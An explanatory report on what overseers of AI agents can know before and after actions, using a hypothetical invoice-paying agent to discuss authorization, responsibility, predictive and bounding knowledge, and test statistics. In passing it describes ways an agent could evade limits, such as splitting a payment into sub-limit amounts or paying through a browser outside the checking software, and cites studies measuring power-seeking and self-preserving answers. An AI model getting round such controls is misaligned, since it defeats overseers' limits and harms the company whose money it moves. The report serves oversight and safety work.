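# What an overseer must know before and after an AI system acts

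## Who authorizes an AI system's actions, and at what moment

The overseer of an AI system is the person or body that permits the system to act and can refuse, limit or withdraw that permission. This permission, called authorization, may cover one action, a plan, or a whole class of actions for as long as the overseer lets it stand. Authorization has become a practical matter because many AI systems now send messages, change files and pay bills, as well as write text for people to read. An overseer can learn some things about such a system before it acts and others only afterwards. How much of this an overseer needs to know to authorize actions responsibly, and by when, is still an open question.

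### Agents and tool calls

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys the methods for keeping agents within their permissions. It starts from the problem that the user states a goal, but the agent picks the steps as it gathers information. Depending on the route it takes to that goal, the agent may read different records and have different effects outside, so permission for one route need not cover another.

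In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company uses an agent to pay its supplier invoices. The agent makes 200 payments a month, averaging 2,000 euros each, or roughly ten payments and 20,000 euros on a normal working day. It may pay only payees on an approved list, up to 5,000 euros per payment and 40,000 euros per day. The company checks the accounts every five working days.

The language model inside this agent does not contact the bank directly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the division of labour in *How tool use works*. Programmers first give the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes, such as a payment tool with fields for the payee, the amount and the invoice number. To make a payment, the model produces a structured request, called a tool call, that names the tool and fills in the fields. The surrounding software reads the request, runs the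 operation (here it sends an order to the bank) and returns the result to the model, which makes another call or stops. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps and includes refunds for lost orders among its examples.

An overseer's software can step in between a request and its execution only if it runs the tool itself. It can then compare the amount with the 5,000-euro limit, hold the call until a person has looked at it, or refuse it. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the customer's software normally receives the call and its result together, too late to stop the operation. An overseer therefore has to know where each tool runs as well as what it does.

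Having a tool also doesn't give an AI system permission to use it in every way the tool allows. The payment tool may accept any account number in Europe, but the system is authorized to pay only the approved payees.

### One action, a plan or a standing permission

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes three levels of authorization in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. In Manual mode, the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it reads, explores and writes a plan, and it normally edits nothing until the user approves. Approval also switches the session to another mode, and the user chooses whether to confirm each edit or let the agent continue without routine questions. Users can also give standing permission by writing rules that approve certain commands in advance, by choosing auto mode, in which a second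 model reviews actions in the user's place, or by bypassing nearly all the checks.

The invoice agent could work at any of these levels. A clerk could confirm every payment or approve a list of the week's fifty invoices on Monday morning. Or the finance director could set the limits once and let the agent pay, as in the figures above. Putting a system into service also gives it a standing permission, usually a broad one.

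Two terms from Zhou and Zhang help describe how these levels combine. A "grant" delegates part of a user's authority to the agent under stated conditions, while an "approval" is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation or of a wider grant. The invoice agent holds a grant for payments up to 5,000 euros, so it would need an approval to pay an invoice of 7,000 euros.

Standing permission is already common among programmers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of command-line users had written a rule that approves commands in advance. About 62% of users had bypassed the permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again", and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, partly because people seemed to approve individual requests out of habit. These figures cover one product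 and come from its maker, and programmers can often undo what an agent has done to their files. The figures therefore give little indication of what a finance department would or should permit.

Other designers have been more cautious. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run computations. An agent can be set to only propose changes, to act with confirmation, or to act without it. The designers have not moved any class of action to the last setting. Reading and editing files inside the user's own project folders need no approval, and neither does reading elsewhere. Writing anywhere else in the user's home folder always needs approval, because an agent might otherwise alter the file that holds its own permissions.

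A standing permission needs clear limits. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) calls the set of actions that an overseer has authorized in advance a "delegation envelope", and notes that institutions have long approved rules instead of each individual act. An action is inside the envelope only if it fits the task, rests on admissible evidence, follows the permitted procedure and falls within the actor's authority. For the invoice agent, this might mean that the company owes the money, the agent has used the current payee list, it has matched the invoice to an order, and the amount is within its limits. The agent acts if an action is inside the envelope, asks if it is at the boundary, and refers the matter upwards or abstains if it is outside.

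Software can check an amount exactly, but whether the company really owes the money may be a matter of judgement. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a version for uncertain conditions. The agent may take an action *a* only if

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

where R(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. They also show that permission for each step is not permission for the sequence. An institution may let a person draft a payment and may let the same person approve payments, yet forbid anyone to do both for the same one. The invoice agent could get round its limit in a similar way, by settling a bill of 14,700 euros in three payments of 4,900. All this is a conceptual proposal, which its authors have not tested in a working system, and "authorized" in their sense means only that the action complies with the policy in force. The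 policy may be a bad one.

The wording of an instruction can also leave its scope unclear. Suppose a supplier writes that its bank account has changed. An order to "pay the invoices" hardly settles whether the agent may update the payee list. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether language models can tell if an instruction already covers a proposed action, by having them choose between acting, asking for permission, requesting missing information and refusing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) reserves standing permission by default for routine, low-stakes tasks whose effects are easy to reverse. Paying invoices is routine, but a company cannot count on getting a transfer back, so a good deal depends on the limits placed on the permission.

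### Before, during and after the action

People can supervise an AI system when they design it, while it runs, and in hindsight. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) takes this division from earlier work. The company supervises the invoice agent beforehand by testing it, drawing up the payee list and setting the limits. While the agent runs, a clerk or a program can stop a payment. The five-day check of the accounts comes afterwards.

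*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for what people do before or during operation to prevent a failure, and "oversight" for review after the fact and for governance. This report follows most writers in using "oversight" for all of it, which is more convenient. The distinction still shows that prevention requires either limits that someone has defined in advance or a person who judges on the spot. A fuel injector works too fast for anyone to supervise each squirt, so engineers have to define its limits completely before it runs. Agents are getting closer to that situation. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report warns that agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm.

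An authorization can also go out of date between when the overseer gives it and when the agent uses it. Zhou and Zhang observe that the agent's plan is often incomplete at the start, and that delayed operations can still run after their approvals are no longer valid. For example, a clerk may approve a payment on Monday for Wednesday, and a colleague may remove the supplier from the approved list on Tuesday. Or the bank may fail to confirm a transfer, and the agent may try again and pay the supplier twice. Checking only the original request would not catch either mistake.

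The overseer is often several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, an activity that organisations often divide among their staff. The paper distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns over many cases and redesign or retrain the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. In the company, the clerk may know about today's payment, the software developer about last month's error rate and the auditor about the rules, and none of them needs to know what the other two know.

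### Control and knowledge as conditions of responsibility

Philosophers usually recognise two conditions that a person must meet to deserve praise or blame for an action. The first concerns control, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out a standard notion of it, that the person could have done something else. The second, called the epistemic condition, concerns knowledge.

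The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses a small accident to explain what a person must be aware of to be responsible for an action. John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems blameless. Four kinds of awareness look relevant: of what he was doing, of its moral significance, of its possible consequences and of the alternatives open to him. Some philosophers hold that John must have foreseen a broken arm to be blameworthy, others that he need only have foreseen that somebody might get hurt, and many ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable instead of whether he foresaw it. This disagreement matters for overseers of AI, who cannot list every particular mistake an invoice agent might make but can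 foresee that it might pay the wrong party.

Ignorance does not always excuse a person. If John had thrown away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign describing what the button did, most philosophers would blame him for his ignorance. A finance director who switches on the invoice agent without opening its test results is in much the same position. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that John deserves blame for his ignorance only if he was aware that he was doing wrong when he threw the booklet away. On that view, many careless people would escape blame.

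### What makes an overseer effective

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, apply these ideas to people who supervise AI systems. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and propose that an effective overseer needs four things, which together are also enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They equate having the first three with being morally responsible, so on their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions.

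Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a member of an admissions committee may need only the freedom to disregard the system's recommendation. A stop button that does not work is a pseudo-option, and a person with no other option can only watch. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of available options affects people's sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. The screen showed six actions, and participants could choose from all six, four, two or only one of them. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt that they had known less. Among the others, having two options or six made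 no significant difference. The participants were not experts, no real drone was involved, and feeling responsible is not the same as being responsible. The result is still relevant to any clerk whose screen offers little besides an "approve" button.

Self-control means overseers can decide on a course of action and follow it through. They can lose it through exhaustion or because the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Ditz and colleagues add threats as another cause, since someone who acts under duress carries out another person's decision. Overseers have fitting intentions when they want to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who supervises a university's admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. The oversight fails even if this person has all the power and knowledge the role requires.

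Epistemic access is the knowledge condition applied to a new setting. Sterz and colleagues define it as sufficient knowledge of one's decision situation: what the system is doing, what state it is in, what risks it poses, how one can intervene and what would happen if one did. They leave "sufficient" vague on purpose, because different settings call for different amounts of knowledge, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. A standing permission leaves a wide gap in this knowledge, because the director who sets the invoice agent's limits is deciding today about payments that no supplier has yet requested.

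Three kinds of knowledge might help such an overseer meet the knowledge condition. Predictive knowledge is a justified expectation of what a system will do, or of what will result, under stated conditions. Explanatory knowledge is knowing the causes of a system's action well enough to say what would have changed it. Bounding knowledge is knowing that, under stated assumptions, a system cannot do a certain thing, whatever it tries.

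## Prediction, explanation and bounds defined

People easily confuse these kinds of knowledge. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 crowdworkers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned predictability unprompted. Yet an overseer may predict an agent's payments well without knowing why it makes them. Another overseer may be unable to predict or explain the payments but still know that none will exceed 5,000 euros.

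### Predictive knowledge

Predictive knowledge is a calibrated probability for an action or an outcome, given a distribution of situations. Call a situation *x*. For the invoice agent, *x* includes the invoice, the order, the payee list and the agent's instructions, and a distribution *D* gives how often each such situation comes up. The overseer's forecast *q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* will happen in situation *x*. Here *y* may be an action ("the agent pays supplier 14") or an outcome ("the right supplier gets the money"). The forecast is calibrated if, for every number *p*,

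Pr(*y* happens | the forecast was *p*) = *p*.

If the overseer gives each payment in a group a 2% chance of going wrong, about 2% of them should go wrong. The overseer also needs grounds for the forecast, such as test results, because a forecast that is right by luck doesn't count as knowledge.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose the agent gets four of its 200 monthly payments wrong. A clerk who gives every payment a 2% chance of being wrong is calibrated, but can't tell which ones to check. Now suppose all four errors fall among the 20 invoices that arrive as scanned paper. A second clerk who gives those a 20% chance and the other 180 a 0% chance is also calibrated, and can hold back the 20 and release the rest.

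A proper scoring rule measures how much better the second clerk is. It is a penalty that forecasters minimize, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The first clerk's average score is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 and the second clerk's is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016. The difference between their scores looks small only because errors are rare.

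*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines the unpredictability of a system with such a rule. In simplified notation,

*Q*(*D*, *F*) = the minimum, over all *q* in *F*, of the average of *S*(*q*, *y*),

where *S* is the penalty and *F* is the set of forecasting methods that someone can afford to use. Unpredictability therefore depends on the forecaster as well as the system. The paper imagines six self-driving cars that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a simple formula with one variable predicts each of them well. Two more require both variables, and the last two show no pattern that a simple formula could capture. Some unpredictability remains however good the forecaster is. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast still has an average Brier score of 0.21.

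A system can be predictable without being good. An agent that always paid the wrong supplier would have an unpredictability of zero. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes finding a "validity envelope", the largest part of *D* in which the system performs well enough and the forecasts are accurate enough. If the company tolerates no errors, the invoice agent's envelope is the 180 invoices that do not arrive on scanned paper. This holds only for that *D*, so if a big supplier changes its invoice format, the second clerk's 0% may no longer be correct.

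### Explanatory knowledge

Explanatory knowledge is a causal account that supports claims of the form "had *X* differed, the agent would have done *Y*". *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) describes the interventionist theories of causation that this definition draws on. On these theories, *C* causes *E* if and only if some possible intervention on *C* would change *E* or the probabilities of its values. An intervention is an experimental change to *C* that can affect *E* only through *C*.

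An explanation consists of a true causal generalisation, *E* = *f*(*C*), and the actual value, *C* = *c*, which together imply that *E* = *e*. The generalisation must also give the values that *E* would have taken if *C* had been different. This condition rules out irrelevant facts. A man who takes birth-control pills does not become pregnant, but the pills do not explain this, since he would not have become pregnant without them.

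Suppose the invoice agent pays the wrong one of two approved suppliers with nearly identical names. The company's developer reruns the case with a supplier number added to the invoice, and the agent pays the right one. If this happens reliably, the developer can explain that the agent relied on the name and would have paid correctly if the invoice had included a supplier number.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of language models in this way. One model, Gemma-3-27B, misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min". The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names, but in only one of 30 when the inputs had the neutral names "a" and "b". The misleading names explain the error in the sense that changing them nearly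 removes it.

This experiment did not show what happened inside the model, and Karvonen and colleagues explicitly limit their explanations to behaviour. Similarly, a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. Many philosophers would also want the mechanism. For an overseer, an explanation without the mechanism is a reasonable minimum, because it already identifies something to change.

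Explanations also differ in how widely they apply. Hooke's law correctly gives the force of a stretched spring, but only up to a certain extension. Philosophers use the term "invariance" for the range of changes over which a generalisation holds. The developer's explanation might hold only for those two suppliers, or for any pair of similar names, which would make it far more useful.

### Bounding knowledge

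Bounding knowledge is a claim about every input and every output in a stated set. It has the form

for every *x* in *X* and every output *a* in *A*, the forbidden event does not happen,

together with the assumptions on which the claim rests. It contains no probabilities and no distribution. For the invoice agent, the inputs are all the messages and documents it could receive, and the outputs are all the payment calls it could make. The bound is that if the bank receives a payment order from the agent, the amount is at most 5,000 euros and the payee is on the approved list. The company can know this without knowing anything about the language model, provided that the software between the model and the bank refuses every other call.

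Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, state such bounds as a condition on the system's state before an action, the action itself, the external event that results, and the state afterwards. The condition must hold for every action the AI could request. They represent the AI as a procedure that may return any value, so the argument doesn't depend on the AI being well trained or well-meaning.

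They also rank guarantees by how many situations each one covers. An empirical guarantee covers tested inputs, a distributional one covers a stated distribution of inputs, and a universal one covers every possible action. Only a universal guarantee is a bound in the full sense, and it requires a proof. The proof also depends on assumptions, for example that every payment passes through the software that checks it. That would be false if the invoice agent could also log in to the bank through a web browser and make payments there.

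Overseers often rely on a tested inability, which is weaker than a limit enforced by software. Suppose that testers spend a month trying to get the agent to alter its own payee list, and it never succeeds. The company might conclude that no attempt could succeed, but its evidence comes only from the attempts so far. The testers may have missed a method that works, or the agent may not have tried very hard. A more capable model might also succeed where this one failed, whereas a 5,000-euro limit in the software stays in place when the company upgrades the model.

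### Which kind implies which

A bound always gives a little predictive knowledge. If no input in *X* can lead to a payment above 5,000 euros, then the probability of such a payment is zero under every distribution over *X*. This forecast therefore stays correct after changes that would make an ordinary one wrong, such as the new invoice format. But it does not help predict which of the permitted payments the agent will make.

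Going from prediction to a bound is much harder, because the probability of the event must be exactly zero and *D* must give every situation in *X* some chance of occurring. A record of 10,000 correct payments establishes neither condition. Three imaginary cases show how much the kinds of knowledge can differ.

In the first, a sealed box prints a number every minute, and a dial hangs on the wall beside it. An observer notices that the number is always twice the reading on the dial, and from then on predicts every number perfectly. The dial may control the box, or a hidden motor may drive them both. The predictions are equally good either way, so the observer has complete predictive knowledge and no explanation. If the observer turns the dial by hand and the numbers change to match, then the dial is a cause, and the observer can say what the box would have printed at another setting, even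 though the box is still sealed. Correctly predicting the effects of one's own changes therefore gives at least a shallow explanation, which prediction from watching alone does not. If the dial has only a hundred settings and the box never changes, anybody who tries them all also has a bound on what the box can print.

Suppose a stranger is in a locked room. The guard outside does not know who the stranger is, what the stranger will do in the next hour, or why. The guard does know that the stranger will not leave, as long as the walls and lock are sound and nobody else has a key. The guard has almost nothing but bounding knowledge, and Moon and Varshney treat the AI model much as the guard treats the stranger. The bound covers only leaving, so the stranger can still shout or break the furniture. It also rests on stronger evidence if an engineer has calculated that nobody could force the door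 with bare hands than if the guard has only noticed that the stranger tried the handle for a week and gave up.

Finally, suppose a car overturns when a tyre bursts at high speed. Investigators find the nail, work out the speed and show that the car would have stayed upright without the nail or at half the speed. This is a good explanation, but nobody had it before the accident, because nobody knew about the nail, and it puts no limit on what cars can do. An explanation is a bound only if its generalisation *f* covers every input in *X* and somebody has checked that *f* never gives the forbidden result. An explanation of a single wrong payment falls far short of meeting these conditions.

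A bound can also explain a few outcomes. If the agent requests 7,000 euros and the software refuses, the payment limit explains why no money moved, since a limit of 10,000 would have let the payment through. It doesn't explain why the agent asked for 7,000.

### Hempel's symmetry thesis

The case of the car conflicts with a well-known theory, on which explaining an event and predicting it are the same piece of reasoning. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions at the time:

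*C*₁, …, *C*ₖ and *L*₁, …, *L*ᵣ together entail *E*.

Here the *C*s are the conditions, the *L*s are the laws and *E* describes the event. One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops, because the heat reaches the glass first and the glass expands, leaving more room inside. The mercury then rises because it warms up and expands more than the glass did. This argument is an explanation if someone gives it after the event and a prediction if they give it beforehand, so on this view the two differ only in what people know at the time. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. They say that a blowout alone is an incomplete explanation of why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from it.

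This symmetry thesis holds that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction and that every adequate prediction is a potential explanation. Hempel later defended the first claim and left the second open.

The barometer is the standard counterexample to the second claim. A sharp fall in its reading predicts a storm but does not explain it, because falling air pressure causes both. As Papineau (1978) points out, the rain would have come even if the barometer had not fallen. Sailors also predicted the tides from the moon long before Newton explained the connection. Suppose the invoice agent tends to pay twice on days when the bank's status page shows a warning, because delays in the bank's network cause both the warning and the repeated attempts. The clerk could use the page to predict double payments, but taking the warning down would not prevent any.

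The first claim has held up better, though it has also been criticized. The philosopher Michael Scriven objected with the example of paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about a quarter of them. Syphilis seems to explain a patient's paresis, yet the best prediction for any one patient with untreated syphilis was that paresis would not develop. Hempel replied that syphilis alone does not explain paresis, just as buying a ticket does not explain winning the lottery. On the interventionist definition, Scriven has a point. Treating the syphilis would have prevented the paresis, so the syphilis is a cause, even though the chance that it would lead to paresis was only about 25%. Similar names may explain the invoice agent's wrong payment in the same way, even though the agent gets most such invoices right.

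Scriven also described a bridge that collapses. Inspectors rule out excessive load and outside damage, which leaves metal fatigue. Their only evidence that the fatigue was severe enough is that the bridge fell. Hempel answered that the thesis is conditional: if people had known how severe the fatigue was, they could have predicted the collapse. This answer preserves the thesis logically, but it is little use to an overseer, who has to decide with the facts available beforehand. For example, a developer's only evidence that a supplier's email was misleading enough to confuse the agent may be that the agent was confused by it.

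Explanation and prediction are still connected. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, suggests that explanations are tools for producing new predictions, without trying to revive the symmetry thesis. According to Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), such tools would be most valuable in situations unlike any that people have observed. A standard mathematical model of learning assumes that the learner's test cases come from the same distribution as the examples, as when a student prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems. Following the physicist David Deutsch, Aaronson wants explanations with "reach", which also cover unobserved situations such as the sudden disappearance of the Sun. In the terms used here, predictive knowledge is tied to *D*, but a good explanation may hold outside it. Whether the explanations that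 people can get from today's AI systems have this reach is an empirical question.

### Predicting actions and predicting outcomes

How well an overseer can predict a system also depends on how detailed the prediction is. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weak player therefore cannot predict them, but can predict with some confidence that Deep Blue will win. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write a convincing story about a character far more intelligent than himself. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the stronger we think a chess program is, the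 surer we become of the result and the less sure of its next move.

A thought experiment shows that the weak player's forecast of the result does not come from forecasts of the moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the weak player gives each a 5% chance. This forecast is sure to be calibrated, though it contains no knowledge of chess. A second program, RandomBlue, picks every move at random according to the weak player's probabilities. The weak player has the same expectations about the next move of either program, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An unlikely move from Deep Blue is a bad sign for the weak player, because the program has probably found something better than the weak player could see, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably just a blunder.

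The weak player's extra knowledge is that Deep Blue selects moves because they lead to winning. This explanatory knowledge is very general, but it allows a prediction of the outcome. The prediction works only if the overseer is right about the system's goal and its ability to achieve it. In a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, the difference disappears because people already know the best moves.

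*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends predicting a system's success or safety rather than its full behaviour, because people often use AI to get results they could not have produced themselves. The finance director may be fairly sure that the agent will have paid all the invoices due by Friday, but unable to say in what order or after which searches. That may be enough, as long as the prediction covers everything that matters. Predicting only that the invoices will be paid leaves out whether the agent will split a large bill to get round its limit.

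Sometimes an action is easier to predict than its outcome. If the agent pays the same rent on the first of every month, anyone can forecast the payment, but whether the money reaches the landlord may depend on whether a thief has taken over the account. Bounds can also apply to either actions or outcomes. If the agent has a limit of 40,000 euros a day and the accounts are checked every five working days, it can send out at most 200,000 euros between checks. The company could lose more than that, because a supplier whom the agent fails to pay may charge interest or stop delivering.

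## What tests show in advance about behaviour and ability

Most of what an overseer can know about an AI system before it acts comes from tests. Testers give the system tasks like those it will meet in use and record what it does. An overseer can use the results to predict how the system will behave and to identify what it is unable to do, but the number of tests limits what anyone can conclude.

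### The rule of three

Suppose the company tries its invoice agent on 600 past invoices, drawn at random, and the agent handles every one correctly. Its failure rate is still unlikely to be exactly zero. Let *p* be the probability of a wrongful payment on any one invoice, and assume that the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* were 2%, or four wrongful payments a month, 600 clean results would have a probability of about one in 180,000, so the company can rule that rate out. If *p* were 0.1%, a clean test would have a probability of 55%, so the company can't rule that out at all. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would give a clean test only 5% of the time:

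(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. This approximation, called the rule of three, comes from solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*.

For 600 invoices the limit is 0.5%. At 200 payments a month, that allows one wrongful payment a month, of 2,000 euros on average. The true rate may be far lower, but this test can't show that it is. The "95%" means that if the rate were any higher than 0.5%, a clean test would have been less than 5% likely, not that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.5%.

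A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.8% for 600 invoices. The company would need to test about 950 invoices in total, with no second failure, to bring the limit back to 0.5%.

By the same rule, testers need about 3*N* clean trials to show that an agent will average no more than one failure in *N* uses. To show that this company's agent will average no more than one wrongful payment a year, or one in 2,400 payments, they would need 7,200 clean invoices, which is three years' worth. An agent that meets this limit still has a fair chance of making at least one wrongful payment in a year. If the finance director wanted the chance of a wrongful payment in any given month to be below 5%, the test would need almost 12,000 clean invoices.

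### Very low failure rates

As the acceptable failure rate falls, the number of trials needed to demonstrate it soon becomes impossible. Aviation authorities want a catastrophic failure of a critical aircraft system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of operation without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers running day and night. If any of them failed and engineers changed the program to fix the fault, they would have to start the count again.

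Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered a popular way round the problem, running several separately written programs and taking a vote. If two invoice agents failed independently, each on 0.5% of invoices, both would fail on only 0.0025%. But the same misleading invoice may well cause both to fail. Testers would have to show that the two almost never fail together, which takes as many trials as testing a single very reliable program.

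Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what someone should expect from a program after watching it run for some time without a failure, with no other evidence about it. Their answer was that it has roughly an even chance of running for as long again. The same holds for invoices. If every value of *p* is equally likely at the outset, the probability that the next *m* payments will all be correct after *n* correct ones is

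(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

After 600 clean payments, the chance that the next 600 will be clean is 601/1,201, or about 50%. To be 99% sure of a clean month, the company would first need nearly 20,000 clean payments.

An overseer usually has other evidence, such as the record of similar systems or the care that went into building this one. Littlewood and Strigini examined several such sources and found that combining them helps, but is far from enough for the most critical uses. This shortfall matters more when a failure would do more harm. A company can probably accept an upper limit of one wrongful payment a month when software caps each payment at 5,000 euros. An overseer who cannot accept even one failure needs assurance other than a test without failures.

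### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

Testers can learn more from a test case by running it many times. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may pay the same invoice correctly on 199 runs and make a wrongful payment on the 200th. A single run would almost certainly miss the wrongful payment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a given query produces a given behaviour its "elicitation probability". They use the elicitation probabilities of a small set of queries to forecast the highest ones in a much larger set.

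Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. *Q*(100), for example, marks off the worst 1% of queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score and fit a straight line:

−ln(−ln *Q*(*n*)) ≈ *a* + *b* ln *n*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten worst queries in the test and then extend the line to values of *n* that the test was too small to reach. They expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

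Every tenfold increase in *n* divides −ln *Q* by the same factor. Suppose the company's developer runs 1,000 test invoices many times each. The worst 1% of them lead to a wrongful payment on at least 1% of runs, and the single worst does so on 5% of runs. Going from the worst of 100 invoices to the worst of 1,000 therefore divides −ln *Q* by about 1.54, from 4.6 to 3.0. Dividing by 1.54 again gives 1.95, so the worst of 10,000 invoices, about four years' worth, should have a 14% chance of causing a wrongful payment. The worst of 100,000 should have a 28% chance.

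Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions for making it. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries rather than only the worst ones. They also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions when its instructions varied, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

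Accuracy to within a factor of ten is a coarse standard. A forecast of 0.1% that meets it may stand for a true rate anywhere between 0.01% and 1%, and a finance director might well switch the agent on at the lower rate but not at the higher. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one exact wording, which a computer can calculate without sampling. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would produce the behaviour more than half the time. Even so, the method can predict failures that no tester has seen, which the rule of three cannot.

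*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a related approach, with a more efficient way of estimating each query's risk. It starts from 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each, 7,725 in all. Estimates from 30% of these gave a reliable forecast of the worst-case risk in the other 70%. Because both parts came from the same pool, this is evidence that forecasts can remain reliable at a larger scale, but not that they do so for different kinds of queries.

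### One correct answer and consistent correct answers

A system's average accuracy does not show whether it fails occasionally on everything or always on a few things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variants that may change the names or the layout but require the same skill.

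The researchers, who work at Google, collected six answers to each question from each of 18 models. If *c* of the six are correct, the accuracy on a single try is *c*/6. The probability that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things out of *c*. A model with five correct answers out of six scores 83% on the first measure but only 5/15, or 33%, on the second. The strictest measure requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, 16 in all.

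The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the strictest measure they averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Yet all five solved every family at least once in 16 tries, so they had the ability but didn't use it consistently. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

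These figures also show that failures cluster. If a model with 97% accuracy failed at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time, well below the 85.8% that the best models managed. The best models' failures must therefore fall largely on a few difficult families. Questions about visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with them than with text. Clustered failures are better for an overseer than scattered ones, because a clerk can hold back the difficult cases, as with the invoices on scanned paper.

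Kelly and colleagues included a question or variant in their test only if at least one model in a panel had failed it, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks. The models also answered in a single turn without tools, whereas an invoice agent takes many steps and can go wrong at each. Individual volunteers answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had removed the ones that people found hardest.

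### When use differs from the test

All these calculations assume that cases in use come from the same distribution as the test cases. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave the effect of distribution changes to later work. Suppose none of the company's 600 test invoices announced a change of bank account, but four of the 200 that arrive each month do, and the agent gets half of those wrong. It will then make two wrongful payments a month, twice the supposed upper limit, because the test didn't represent the invoices in use, not because of bad luck in sampling.

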